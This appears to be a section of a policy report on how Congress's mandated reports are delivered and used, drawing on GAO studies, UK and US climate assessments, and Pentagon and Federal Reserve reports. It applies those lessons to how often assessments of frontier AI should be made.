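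The two sides disagree mainly about whether to wait for more evidence. Supporters of reports want Congress to learn more before choosing which powers to grant, because that lowers the risk of writing a bad rule into law. Supporters of supervision doubt that Congress would choose in time. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is a compromise that would require testing at once and a recommendation on permanent powers within a year. But the Energy Department could not refuse a dangerous model until Congress had considered that recommendation and passed a second law.

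## Whether mandated reports arrive and are read

Supporters of mandated AI assessments expect a legal deadline to produce a report, while sceptics expect nobody to read it. The AI mandates are too new to test either expectation, but Congress has required reports on other subjects since 1789. There is more evidence about whether those reports arrived than about whether anyone read them. The evidence on delivery still has large gaps because nobody has a complete list of the reports agencies owe.

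### Nobody watched the whole system

The GAO (1981) counted 2,680 reporting requirements in fiscal year 1980. To meet them, some 250 agencies sent about 4,000 reports a year to about 50 committees. Agencies put the cost at more than $80 million, a figure the GAO did not verify.

No office tracked all the reporting requirements or was responsible for asking for missing reports. The Clerk of the House listed reports addressed to the full Congress. The Senate logged the reports it received but had no list of those due. The GAO ran its own database, which had left out one-time reports in the past. Some reports went straight to committees, and neither chamber recorded them. The White House budget office approved reports that the President had to submit, but it checked only that they did not contradict the administration's policy.

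For fiscal year 1979, the GAO compared the due dates of 1,132 mandated reports with the dates the House received them. More than three-quarters arrived over 30 days late, and half arrived over 180 days late. The GAO grouped the rest as zero to 30 days late, so its figures don't show how many were on time. It left out another 868 requirements because they were not due that year or depended on an event whose date it could not determine.

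Congress caused some of the delay by drafting some laws vaguely. These required agencies to report "whenever appropriate" or "from time to time", which makes lateness impossible to define. But the GAO also thought agencies were late because nobody was checking. It recommended a single system to identify each requirement, log the report, follow up if it was overdue, send it to the right people and collect their feedback on whether it had helped. The Clerk, the Secretary of the Senate and the budget office all agreed that Congress needed something like this. Two studies in the early 1970s had already called for better monitoring.

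### The Pentagon has no figure for lateness

The Defense Department matters most for AI mandates because so many of them are in the annual defence act. The department counted 513 new reporting requirements from Congress in fiscal year 2000 and 1,429 in fiscal year 2020. Both totals include briefings and requests in committee reports.

GAO's *Defense Management* (2022) draws on interviews with officials from 11 parts of the Defense Department that together accounted for more than 80 percent of its reporting requirements in 2020. The auditors did not check the dates on a sample of reports, and they did not report what share were late. The department's legislative affairs office, which runs the process, told them that it did not track timeliness consistently and that interest in it depended on who was in charge. About two-thirds of the active requirements had no fixed due date because another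 event or report triggered them.

A count from the department's tracking system would have been wrong anyway, because the legislative affairs office was sometimes slow to close an entry after a report had gone out. The system could then show a report as overdue when Congress already had it. The office required a copy of the covering letter as proof of delivery and would not accept a courier's receipt.

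The interviews were more useful for explaining delays, many of which began before anyone started writing the reports. The office needed three to six months to find the requirements in new legislation and assign them. Elizabeth Field, the GAO director responsible for the review, told Federal News Network that this could be a big problem because some reports are due within a year of enactment. Officials in seven of the 11 components said they could do their own search in days or weeks, and they often did, duplicating the office's work. The office also misassigned some requirements. One component thought more than 90 percent of its assignments were correct, but another typically contested a quarter to a half of the assignments it received.

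Staff then copied the details by hand into other tracking systems, because the systems could not exchange data. The department delivered most finished reports on paper. Congressional staff told the auditors that they could not easily find reports they had already received. This is a particular problem for recurring assessments, because much of their value comes from comparing each edition with the previous one.

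At that pace, a short deadline for an AI report would be hard to meet. The 2026 defence act gave the department about six months to update Congress on security rules for AI contractors, and assigning the task could have taken half or all of that time. The process may be faster now. By 2022 the armed services committees had begun sending the department spreadsheets of its reporting requirements, and the GAO expected this to save a lot of time.

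The GAO recommended that the legislative affairs office consult the people who prepare the reports. Officials in ten of the 11 components had not known the extent of the reforms already under way. The GAO also recommended that the office set goals for the process and collect data on whether it was meeting them. The department agreed to both recommendations, but the GAO still lists them as open. The Deputy Secretary clarified who assigns reports in a December 2024 memorandum, but by February 2026 the department had not issued its revised instructions. It has also improved the tracking system, but four years after the audit it has not shown the GAO any goals or the data to measure them, including how often its reports are late.

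### What the public collection can show

The online collection that the Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act created could eventually provide better evidence. Agencies must deposit a copy of each report between 30 and 60 days after sending it to Congress, according to the Government Publishing Office's guide for agencies. In 2026 the office announced that the collection held more than 1,000 reports from 90 agencies, twice as many as in October 2024.

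The publishing office still needs a list of the reports it should receive. Schuman (2024) asked House appropriators to have one drawn up so that the office could check whether agencies were complying. The American Governance Institute later brought in a technologist, Dave Zvenyach, to find out whether software could do this (Congressional Data Coalition, *Interview with Dave Zvenyach*). He presented preliminary findings in June 2026 (slides in Congressional Data Coalition, *Who is complying with the CMRA?*).

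Zvenyach first extracted the reporting duties from the Clerk's list, a 476-page PDF. His software missed six pages that were oriented differently from the rest. Those pages contained 47 duties, including all of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, so the error could easily have led to a false finding about that agency if it had gone unnoticed.

He then tried to match the duties with the deposited reports in two ways. The stricter method compared the laws cited on each side and used a language model to judge doubtful cases. It matched 22 percent of the reports and found at least one deposited report for 92 duties. Many reports had no usable citation, so the software had nothing to compare.

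The more generous method started from the reports. For each one, a language model chose the most likely duty from those listed for the agency, and ordinary software checked whether the citation, wording or agency supported the choice. A second pass also searched other agencies' duties, because the Clerk's list has some reports under the wrong agency. The method matched 62 percent of the reports and found deposits for 266 duties.

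Those results are about 3 and 8 percent of the duties on the Clerk's list, but neither is a compliance rate, because deposits began only in October 2023, some duties may not have come due since then, and the Act doesn't cover every duty. It covers reports addressed to the House or Senate regardless of the age of the law requiring them, but it covers reports addressed to committees only under newer laws, and it exempts several committees. Zvenyach tried strict and broad readings of these rules, and under each one, most of the duties that plausibly required a deposit had none.

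The interview contains a different version of the result, in which the office has received fewer than a third of the nearly 3,300 mandated reports. That fraction is the number of deposited reports divided by the number of reporting duties, but one duty can produce several reports, and many of the deposited reports matched no duty on the list.

A missing deposit also doesn't mean that an agency never wrote the report. The agency may have delivered it to Congress and forgotten to deposit a copy, or the report may be exempt. Under an older law, a committee chair can have a report withheld from publication, according to *44 U.S.C. § 7247*. The report may also be in the collection with a citation that matches nothing. A report's presence in the collection is better evidence than its absence, because agencies are supposed to deposit a report only after submitting it to Congress. Zvenyach's study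 therefore shows that the collection is far from complete, but not how many reports Congress is missing.

### Deadlines that a court enforces

The best large-scale evidence on legal deadlines covers regulations rather than reports. Atherley's *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (2015), written for the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, examined deadlines Congress set for agencies to propose or finish regulations between 1995 and 2014, as listed in the government's published agenda of regulations. Agencies met 47.4 percent of the 2,684 deadlines with usable data. Atherley counted many kinds of agency action as meeting a deadline and gave agencies the benefit of the doubt where a date was imprecise, so the true figure may be lower.

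Courts had set just under 600 other deadlines, usually after someone sued, and agencies met nearly 80 percent of those. One of Atherley's examples began in 1993, when a union and the campaign group Public Citizen asked the workplace safety agency to limit exposure to hexavalent chromium, a hazardous industrial chemical. The agency started work on a rule but had not finished it by 2002, when a court ordered it to proceed. The two sides settled on a timetable, and the agency published its proposal and its final rule on schedule, with the final rule appearing in February 2006.

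Part of the gap between the two rates comes from comparing different agencies. More than 500 of the court deadlines applied to the Interior Department and the Environmental Protection Agency, which were also the best at meeting deadlines from Congress. The Environmental Protection Agency met 64.5 percent of its deadlines from Congress and almost 90 percent of those from the courts, which is a smaller gap. A negotiated timetable like the one for chromium is also likely to be more realistic than a date that legislators chose without the agency.

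Even with those qualifications, the study suggests that agencies take a deadline more seriously when somebody can enforce it. Congress usually can't enforce one. Atherley explains that judges have generally refused to hear legislators' lawsuits against agencies, which leaves Congress to pass another law. Outsiders can sometimes sue over a late rule because it affects their health or business, but a late report mostly harms Congress, so there may be nobody with the right to sue. The climate assessment that a judge ordered in 2007 was an exception.

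Stricter enforcement could also produce worse reports. Atherley cites research finding that deadlines made agencies propose rules faster but lowered the quality of the analysis behind them. An agency under a court order to assess frontier AI might meet the deadline with a superficial report.

### What Congress does with the information

In a 1977 book chapter summarised by the GAO, the political scientist John Johannes divided reporting requirements into three groups by their potential use: policy-making studies, "post facto" reports on past actions, and advance notifications. The Congressional Research Service later described similar types. Under one notification requirement, the Secretary of Defense had to tell Congress about any building for the reserve forces that would cost more than $175,000, then wait 30 days before spending the money.

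The waiting period gives legislators a reason to read a notification at once. Most AI assessments are policy-making reports, though, and nothing happens if legislators put those aside. The GAO found that Congress had no way of sorting requirements into groups like these, so it was hard to tell which reports needed a response. Johannes's classification helps show what a report could do, but it doesn't measure how often legislators used any of the three kinds.

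Patrick Mullen's *Congressional Reporting* (2006), a Virginia Tech dissertation, examined the relationship between committees and the agencies that write reports for them, using studies of selected agencies, interviews with people involved in reporting, and House and Senate databases. Mullen found little evidence that anyone managed the requirements systematically, which is almost word for word what the GAO had concluded 25 years earlier. He thought the most serious weakness was that Congress and agencies had no regular process for discussing the reports. An agency might never learn whether its report had been useful, and a committee had no routine occasion to say that it no longer needed one. Because Mullen chose his cases, his study can't be used to estimate how often reporting goes wrong in these ways.

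Legislators seem to make a small difference when they do take up a subject in public. Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, studied improper payments, which an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount. They chose this subject because both parties want fewer such payments and the error rate is comparable across agencies. Using data from fiscal years 2000 to 2021, they compared changes at agencies whose officials had testified at a hearing on the problem with changes at other agencies. Their method accounted for lasting differences between agencies and for events that affected all of them in the same year.

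After a hearing, error rates fell by about 0.1 percentage points a year for agencies and about 0.17 points for individual programmes. This is a modest improvement, since the average programme's rate in 2021 was 5.9 percent. Ban and Hill give the example of a highway programme with $697 million in improper payments and a predicted saving of $99 million.

The result also depends somewhat on the statistical method. A model that estimated a single lasting drop after a hearing gave a larger one, of about 1.5 points, while a newer method showed no clear effect. Committees also don't choose witnesses at random, though Ban and Hill found no sign that a rising error rate made a hearing more likely. They also examined 75 House committee reports that raised the issue and found no definite effect.

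The study is about hearings, but it includes a good example of a recurring mandated report that legislators used. A 2002 law made agencies estimate their improper payments and report on them. At a hearing in 2016, the subcommittee's chairman, Mark Meadows, told a health department official that he wanted specific changes before next year, "when we have this same report that comes out". He had taken in the findings and was using the next report as a deadline. Yet the average error rate was 4.0 percent in 2005 and 5.9 percent in 2021. The programmes included in the average changed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but there is no sign that years of reports and about 80 hearings came close to solving the problem.

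Error rates also tended to rise in the year of a hearing before they fell. Ban and Hill think the most likely reason is that agencies looked harder and found mistakes they had missed. Similarly, when California questioned its agencies more thoroughly, its count of high-risk systems rose from zero to six. If a second AI assessment finds more dangers than the first, legislators will need to know whether the technology became more dangerous or the assessors looked more thoroughly.

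The defence act for fiscal year 2023 provides a less encouraging case. It required the GAO to report every six months for two years on how quickly the Pentagon reviewed the GAO's draft reports. The Pentagon comments on these drafts and checks them for sensitive or secret information. According to the first report, the Pentagon's delays made the GAO late in reporting to Congress. The GAO was independent, had the data it needed and delivered all four reports.

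The delays got worse while the GAO was reporting on them. The GAO's last report (2025) found that the average time the Pentagon took to comment rose by about 23 percent between December 2022 and November 2024. Reviews for sensitive information took 58 percent longer, and reviews for secrets took 138 percent longer. In the final six months, the Pentagon missed the 30-day deadline for 55 percent of its comments, and one set took 182 days. The delays might have grown even more without the reports, but there is no similar department to compare. Still, regular, accurate, public reporting was not enough to reverse the delays, and an audit of the Pentagon's AI could be delayed by the same reviews.

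### Why reading is hard to measure

None of these studies measured what share of mandated reports anyone in Congress reads. The GAO said in 1981 that it had not tried to judge the reports' quality, how much people used them or whether they affected legislation. Ban and Hill could study hearings because Congress keeps transcripts and witness lists, but there is no comparable record of whether anyone reads a report.

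Counting citations would miss much of a report's influence. A committee aide might read an AI assessment, realise that a draft clause would exempt the most dangerous models, and remove the clause without mentioning the report to anyone. Citations can also overstate that influence, because a member may quote a report to support a position he already held. Asking aides directly would be unreliable too, since few will want to admit that they ignored a report their committee ordered.

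The Congressional Research Service's *Proposed Changes to Statutory Process for Reexamination of Congressional Reporting Requirements* (2024) points out that legislators sometimes intend a report for the public, outside groups or staff within an agency. Such a report could serve its purpose even if no committee opened it.

Writing a report can also change the agency that writes it. Suppose officials preparing an assessment discover that operators can't switch off one of the agency's AI systems, and they fix the problem before the report goes out. The report would then describe a system that works properly, so legislators would have no reason to act on it. A researcher looking for decisions based on the report would find none, even though the mandate had made the system safer.

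Researchers could detect some of these effects if they planned for them. The feedback that the GAO proposed in 1981 would take little work to collect. When a committee received a report, its staff could note who had read it and whether it had affected anything. Auditors looking for changes inside an agency would have to record how it tested and controlled its AI before the first assessment was due, then check again afterwards. They still have time to do this for the Pentagon's framework for assessing AI models, which is due in June 2027.

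## When recurring assessments have changed policy in other fields

Governments in other fields have published recurring assessments for decades, long enough to look for effects on policy. Five well-known examples are the UK Climate Change Committee's reports, the US National Climate Assessment, the Pentagon's former Quadrennial Defense Review, the Pentagon's yearly report on China's military, and the Federal Reserve's twice-yearly report to Congress. The best evidence of influence comes from Britain, where Parliament has to set a legal limit on emissions after hearing the committee's advice. The committee has had much less success with recommendations that the government only has to respond to.

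| Assessment | Author | Frequency | Who must respond | Decision it feeds | Clearest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Climate Change Committee | Independent experts | Progress report yearly, advice on emissions limits every five years | The government | Legal limits on emissions | Parliament adopted the advised limits |
| US National Climate Assessment | Scientists working for a federal programme | At least every four years | Nobody | None in particular | Evidence for a 2009 finding on greenhouse gases |
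| Quadrennial Defense Review | The Pentagon | Every four or five years, 1997 to 2014 | Nobody | Military plans and budgets | More special forces after 2006 |
| Report on China's military | The Pentagon | Yearly since 2000 | Nobody | None in particular | No decision traced |
| Monetary policy report | The Federal Reserve | Twice a year | Nobody, but the chair must testify | None in Congress | No decision traced |

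### The UK Climate Change Committee

Parliament created the committee in the Climate Change Act 2008. Its members are mostly technical experts, and in its first decade it had about 30 staff and an average budget of £3.7 million a year, according to Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2018), in *The role of independent bodies in climate governance*. Every five years the committee recommends a carbon budget, a cap on the country's total emissions over a five-year period, and Parliament must then set one in law about 12 years before the period begins. The committee also reports to Parliament on progress every year, with detailed recommendations, and the government must reply by law.

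Parliament has nearly always accepted the committee's main figure for a carbon budget. In 2009 it adopted the first three budgets as advised. Two years later the Treasury and others opposed the proposed fourth budget, which required emissions in the mid-2020s to be about half their 1990 level. Parliament passed it anyway, on condition that the government review it. The committee advised in the review that there was no legal or economic basis for a change, and the budget stayed the same. In 2016 Parliament adopted the recommended fifth budget, a 57 percent cut by 2030.

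Some of the committee's advice had less effect. Parliament never tightened the second and third budgets as the committee wanted, and it left international shipping out of the fifth. It included both international shipping and aviation in the sixth budget, set in 2021.

These budgets are the clearest direct effect on law in the five cases, because Parliament put a number from the committee's advice into a statute. Ministers might have chosen similar numbers without the committee, but the dispute in 2011 suggests the advice made a difference. The Treasury is a powerful opponent, and a lower figure would have been easier to defend if an independent body had not already published a higher one.

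The yearly progress reports also have one fairly well-documented success. The committee argued for reforming the electricity market in its 2009 report and kept promoting the idea until Parliament passed the reforms in 2013. Averchenkova and colleagues consider the committee "instrumental" in this. They base this on the order of events and on debates in Parliament, which can't show what ministers would have done without the committee. The study also discloses that Fankhauser, who helped write it, had previously been a member of the committee.

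The government has rejected far more of the committee's recommendations than it has accepted. Dudley, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies*, compared the recommendations in the committee's progress reports from 2009 to 2020 with the government's written replies. The government responded to 592 of the 700 recommendations and accepted 23 percent of the 592. It accepted only 2 percent in full, though the study's wording leaves it unclear whether that means 2 percent of all the replies (about 12 recommendations) or of the acceptances (about three).

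The government avoided a clear answer in many of its other replies, which shows that a duty to respond doesn't guarantee a substantive response. CAST's *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025), a summary of the same research, reports that the government rejected 47 percent of the recommendations on cutting emissions and gave non-committal replies to another 31 percent, such as promising to "explore" or "consult on" a proposal.

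An acceptance rate is also an imperfect measure of influence. A government can accept a recommendation in writing and then do nothing, or accept one that describes what it had already decided to do. Dudley and colleagues found that the government was more receptive to recommendations without numerical targets. A committee could therefore raise its acceptance rate by asking for less or by making vaguer recommendations.

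### The US National Climate Assessment

The law sets a deadline for the American climate assessment but does not require anyone to respond to it. Hundreds of experts have written the five editions so far, and federal agencies, the public and a committee of the National Academies have reviewed the drafts. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)* (2025) explains that the assessment provides information for decisions, such as those about infrastructure and disaster planning, but does not direct agencies to act.

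The first National Climate Assessment appeared in 2000 and the second in 2009. The GAO's *Climate Change Assessment* (2005) noted the missed deadline in between and recommended that officials either plan the next assessment to arrive on time or ask Congress for more than four years. But the George W. Bush administration did not produce a single, combined assessment until it lost a 2007 lawsuit in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Officials published that assessment in May 2008, just before the court's deadline, and the full second edition a year later.

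The Environmental Protection Agency used that second edition almost immediately. In December 2009 it formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which gave it a legal basis for limiting emissions from new cars. The agency relied on the federal programme's assessments along with reports from the United Nations climate panel and the National Academies, though it would probably have reached the same conclusion from the other reports alone. A 2007 Supreme Court ruling had already required it to address the question. The second Trump administration has since moved to undo the finding.

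In April 2025 that administration cancelled the contract that supplied most of the programme's staff and dismissed the people writing the sixth edition, which is due by law in 2027. The programme's website, with all the earlier editions, was offline by July. Climate.us' *Climate experts respond to the government's plan* (2026) links to a copy of the fifth edition that the group now hosts outside government.

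The administration did not ask Congress to repeal the duty. It later rebuilt the office that produces the assessment and put a critic of mainstream climate science in charge, as Waldman reported in July (*The administration has a new climate change office*, 2026). The new director, Matthew Wielicki, has called climate change an "imaginary problem" (Eos, *A climate skeptic will oversee the National Climate Assessment*). In September Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to the White House asking it to remove him (*Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Removal of Wielicki*, 2026), but as a member of the minority party she can't compel it to do so.

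On 25 August 2026 the programme and the White House science office proposed amending the fifth edition, published in 2023, to warn that its highest-emission scenarios are "implausible". The amendment would add no such warning to the lowest-emission scenario, according to Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study*. Under the proposal, federal agencies should not treat the worst case as likely or even "policy-relevant", according to Frazin (2026), in *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report*.

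In *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment*, the climate scientist Kopp (2026) agrees that no one should expect the highest scenario. One set of projections gives it about a 0.5 percent chance of being reached or exceeded by 2100. But he argues that the assessment already labelled this scenario "Very High", and that an unlikely outcome can still be relevant to policy. Engineers design flood defences for events that they don't expect in any given year. The same dispute could easily arise over an AI assessment, because many experts also consider the worst outcomes feared from frontier AI unlikely.

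The process also drew objections. The public had 15 days to comment on changes to a report of about 2,000 pages. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration Interference on Climate Assessment, Supports Scientists* objects that the amendment named no authors and showed no sign of peer review.

Officials' effort to change the assessment is indirect evidence that it matters, because they would have had little reason to tell agencies how to read a report that no agency used. But they may also have wanted to make a political point, and the instruction doesn't identify any decision that the assessment had affected.

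Some of the dismissed scientists are continuing their work outside government, according to SEJ's *After Trump Scraps Key Climate Report, Scientists Plow Ahead Anyway* (2026). That may preserve much of the science, but it won't satisfy the 1990 act. The Congressional Research Service also cautions that a similar cancelled assessment, on nature, might not carry the authority of a government report if it is published independently.

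Congress may therefore get the sixth edition the law requires, but not a trustworthy one. If the new office delivers a short, dismissive document in 2027, a judge might refuse to review its adequacy, as happened with the report on Pacific migration. Opponents of the existing assessment also cite the law. A draft proposal, CWG's *Summary of Errors in the Fifth National Climate Assessment*, argues that the 2023 edition failed to meet the law's requirements and that the government must replace it.

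### The Pentagon's Quadrennial Defense Review

From the late 1990s, Congress required the Pentagon to review its whole strategy about every four years, including the size of the armed forces and the money they would need. The Pentagon published five reviews, in 1997, 2001, 2006, 2010 and 2014.

The 2006 review called for a 15 percent increase in special operations forces and a one-third increase in active-duty Army Special Forces battalions. Over the following years, the Army added a battalion to each of its five active Special Forces groups. The expansion closely matches the review, but it is weak evidence that the reporting requirement changed anything. The Secretary of Defense was responsible for both the review and the budget request, and he could have asked for more of these troops without a review because the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had already given him a reason to want them.

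The review suffered because the department was assessing its own plans. Every armed service had programmes to protect, so the drafters had a reason to choose wording that all the services could accept. Critics complained that the process took a lot of staff time and mostly justified what the department was already doing. Because the review was public, it was also awkward to discuss which threats the military could not handle. In 2014 Buck McKeon, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, objected that the latest review had started from the available budget instead of from the country's needs, and said he would make the department rewrite it.

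Soon afterwards, in the defence act for fiscal year 2017, Congress replaced the review with a National Defense Strategy, which is classified but has an unclassified summary. The law requires the strategy to set priorities among threats and missions, and an outside commission has reviewed it for Congress. The change shows that legislators can notice when a recurring report isn't working and redesign it, though it took them almost 20 years. Officials can be more candid in a classified document, but the public can't use it to hold anyone to account.

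### The yearly report on China's military

Congress has required a Pentagon report on China's military since the defence act for fiscal year 2000. It covers China's strategy, forces and weapons, and some legislators have proposed adding AI. The Pentagon writes a public version and can put secret material in a classified one. Nobody has to respond to the report, and its deadline isn't tied to any particular vote.

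The Pentagon's annual report on China's military is useful mainly because it covers similar questions every year, so readers can see how its forecasts change. In 2020 the Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 nuclear warheads and would at least double that number within ten years. A year later it expected China to have at least 1,000 by 2030.

Those figures quickly became a standard reference in American arguments about nuclear weapons, so the report has affected debate. But no law or budget decision can clearly be traced to it. Members of the defence committees also receive classified briefings on China, hear from military commanders and read the news, so if they vote for more missiles after reading the report, there is no good way to tell which source persuaded them.

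An annual report on frontier AI would have the same problem. It could become the standard source on how capable the best models are and still have no identifiable effect on what Congress does about them.

### The Federal Reserve's report and testimony

Since 1978 Congress has required the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to report twice a year on its monetary policy and the economy. The chair must also testify about each report before a House committee and a Senate committee. The Federal Reserve sets interest rates without congressional approval, so the hearings let legislators question decisions they don't make.

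Most mandated reports come with no such hearing. Wilhelm (2022), in *Statutory Testimony Requirements*, a Congressional Research Service study, found at least 30 legal requirements to testify, compared with thousands of reporting requirements. The testimony requirements most often apply to the chair of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury Secretary. For instance, a 2020 pandemic relief law required both to testify every quarter about the emergency lending it authorised.

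Officials who are legally required to testify before Congress generally do. Wilhelm identified ten who had to testify on a schedule or after a specified event, and nine of them testified at least once during the 2021–2022 Congress. The exception, the director of the Office of Financial Research, had apparently last testified in 2019. This doesn't show that the legal duty caused the appearances, because officials usually testify even when a committee only invites them.

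Most of these laws set no penalty for officials who don't testify. If an official refused, the committee would have to negotiate or issue a subpoena, just as it would without the law. Wilhelm found one clause with a stronger incentive, which bars the Treasury Secretary from supporting certain actions by the International Monetary Fund unless the Secretary certifies that specified conditions hold and, if invited, testifies about them.

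Testimony has an advantage over a written report because legislators can ask follow-up questions, the official can't easily send a junior drafter to answer them, and the public can watch. The Federal Reserve's hearings are also held regularly, so members can ask in July about something the chair told them in February. But hearings take up the committee's time as well as the official's, which limits how many Congress could require.

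The monetary policy report has the modest purpose of making a powerful central bank explain itself regularly in public. No change in interest rates or in the law can clearly be traced to a particular report. Investors follow the accompanying testimony closely for signs of what the bank will do next.

Even this report kept a section that had stopped being useful. The 1978 law required the Federal Reserve to announce target ranges for growth in the money supply. In 1993 its chair, Alan Greenspan, told Congress that the main measure of the money supply had become an unreliable guide to the economy, but the Federal Reserve went on publishing ranges until 2000, when the law no longer required them. Although the chair had to defend the report in person, the section stayed because only Congress could change the list of required contents.

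### Slower effects on debate, spending, courts and agencies

Apart from the British carbon budgets, most of the effects in these cases were gradual and harder to attribute to the assessments. The best evidence about their effect on debate also comes from Britain. Averchenkova and colleagues searched the official record of Parliament from December 2008 to May 2018 and counted 856 mentions of the Climate Change Committee or its subcommittee on adapting to climate change. Mentions of the two bodies equalled about 7 percent of Parliament's mentions of climate change in 2010 and 13 percent in 2017.

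Politicians used the committee's work mostly to criticise the government. Labour, which was in opposition for most of the period, accounted for about 60 percent of the mentions in the House of Commons. In the carbon budget debates, everyone who cited the committee to call for action wanted more climate action, and many of them probably held that view already. The committee's chair, who sat in the House of Lords, made almost 6 percent of all mentions.

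Flood spending is a stronger example. After severe floods in the winters of 2013–14 and 2015–16, members of Parliament used the subcommittee's analysis of past underinvestment to attack cuts to flood defences, and the government eventually agreed to spend more. The floods were the main reason, but because the analysis already existed, critics could use it immediately. A recurring assessment of AI might be similarly useful after a serious accident, when legislators suddenly want to act and have little time to commission a study.

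Courts have also influenced policy, though mainly by enforcing duties other than the duty to reply. In 2022 the High Court in London ruled that the British government's net zero strategy did not comply with the Climate Change Act, partly because ministers had too little information about how their policies would meet the carbon budgets. The government had to produce a new plan. The campaigners who brought the case would have had a much weaker claim if the budgets had been only recommendations in a report, rather than legal limits on emissions.

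An assessment can also change how the government does its own work. After criticism of the first official study of Britain's climate risks, the government asked the committee's experts to collect and interpret the evidence for the next one. This improved the information available for later decisions, though it didn't directly change climate policy.

The British committee's influence on debate has become more contested. Using the same parliamentary records, Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2021), in *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates*, found little sign that politicians had politicised the committee's analysis or used it merely to justify choices they had already made. In a follow-up study of net zero debates from March 2023 to March 2025, Averchenkova, Machani and Pabreja (2026), in *Democratic Innovations for Climate Transitions*, found that government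 members used the committee's evidence to defend fossil fuel investment and policy reversals, while the opposition used it to demand more ambition. They concluded that governments can interpret the committee's findings selectively because its advice is not binding.

### What makes an assessment influential

Whether an assessment is tied to a decision that somebody has to make appears to matter most. The British committee provides an unusually good test, because the same experts advise the same government in two ways. Parliament adopted the committee's recommended figure when it had to set a carbon budget, but the government accepted less than a quarter of the recommendations in a progress report that it only had to answer. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the tie, because politicians can support a target for emissions 12 years away much more easily than a rule that will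 raise the price of new houses next year.

The Quadrennial Defense Review shows that a connection to a budget isn't enough to change policy. It was supposed to guide spending, but the people who ran the programmes under review also wrote it. The China report, which isn't tied to any decision, has contributed to debate but has had no clear effect on law.

Requiring a government to respond to an assessment is useful, but less powerful than it sounds. The US National Climate Assessment carried no such requirement and still provided evidence for the 2009 finding on greenhouse gases. The British government had a duty to respond and still rejected hundreds of recommendations. The main benefit of the duty may be that it creates a record. Dudley and colleagues could calculate an acceptance rate only because the government had answered the recommendations in writing. Nobody could do the same for the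 National Climate Assessment, and a legislator who wants to know why an agency ignored it has no written response to consult.

Required testimony gives legislators a regular chance to ask such questions, but it isn't essential either. The British committee became influential through reports, informal contacts and invitations to speak. In September 2026, for example, a committee of MPs questioned the British committee's chief executive about that year's progress report (Environmental Audit Committee, *Progress on climate change mitigation*, 2026). The Federal Reserve issues a report and must testify, but this has had no clear effect on legislation. Testimony seems better at making an official explain a decision than at changing it.

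Repetition might also help. Dudley and colleagues found that the government was nearly five times as likely to accept a recommendation on adapting to climate change if the committee had made it before. Ministers may need several rounds of discussion before they agree to something, or the committee may have kept repeating the recommendations it thought it could get accepted. But by 2018 the government had largely ignored the committee's repeated warnings about buildings overheating and the need for carbon capture.

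Setting up an expert body does not ensure that it will influence policy. ScienceBrief's *Independent expert advisory bodies facilitate ambitious climate policy responses* cites research suggesting that Denmark's climate council had little influence because Danish parties settled climate policy through agreements among themselves, a process that did not include the council's advice. For AI, this suggests that legislators should find out where decisions will be made before they choose who receives the report.

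Political agreement may explain some of the success credited to the law's design. British parties broadly agreed on climate change in 2008, when they created the committee and accepted its first recommendations. That agreement could have caused both the strong law and the willingness to follow the committee's advice. It has since weakened. In October 2025 the Conservative Party promised to repeal the Climate Change Act if it won the next election (Ward, 2025, *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*), and Parliament's Energy Security and Net Zero Committee concluded in *Zero sum game* (2026) that the old consensus had broken down. If a future government kept the law but stopped adopting the recommended budgets, that would be strong evidence that consensus had mattered more than the legal design.

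### How far the comparison applies to AI

Five cases can't establish a general rule, especially since these five are famous. A report that nobody noticed is unlikely to be on the list, so the typical mandated assessment probably has less influence than these. The evidence also varies in quality. Researchers have tallied how the British government responded to its advisers, but there is little evidence of the two Pentagon reports' influence beyond the order of events.

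Climate policy also moves slowly enough for a long cycle of advice and legislation. Parliament can set a carbon budget 12 years ahead because officials can measure emissions in tonnes and expect that measure to remain meaningful. The danger of an AI model has no equivalent unit, and a limit based on today's tests could be out of date within a year.

A closer equivalent for AI would be a decision that comes up often and concerns something testers can measure. For example, a law could require a regulator to reset the threshold for compulsory safety testing every six months, after receiving advice from an independent body. The regulator would have to choose a threshold even if it rejected the advice. California's yearly review of its definition of a frontier model is a step in this direction, but legislators can keep the old definition after receiving the recommendation.

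## How often to report when capabilities change within months

Legislators usually turn to an assessment when a bill comes up or something goes wrong, perhaps months after it arrives. By then the newest AI models may be well ahead of the ones tested for it. How often a report should come depends on how fast its subject changes, and the subjects an AI assessment should cover change at very different speeds.

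### How old the evidence is

If the lag is L months and a new report arrives every T months, a report's newest evidence is L months old when the report arrives and L + T months old when the next one replaces it. If legislators are equally likely to consult the report at any time in between, that evidence is on average L + T/2 months old when they do.

Suppose some capability of the best models doubles every D months. If a report's latest data are A months old when someone reads it, that capability has since grown by a factor of 2^(A/D).

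Suppose a capability doubles every three months and a yearly report covers it with a six-month lag. By this measure, the best models are already 4 times as capable as the report describes when it comes out. They are 16 times as capable when the information is 12 months old, its average age, and 64 times as capable at 18 months, just before the next report. A quarterly report with a one-month lag is much more current. The capability is about 1.8 times the reported level at the information's average age of two and a half months, and about 2.5 times at its maximum age of four months.

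| Schedule | Lag | Growth at delivery | Growth at average age | Growth just before the next report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 6 months | 4 times | 16 times | 64 times |
| Yearly | 1 month | 1.3 times | 5.0 times | 20 times |
| Quarterly | 6 months | 4 times | 5.7 times | 8 times |
| Quarterly | 1 month | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2.5 times |

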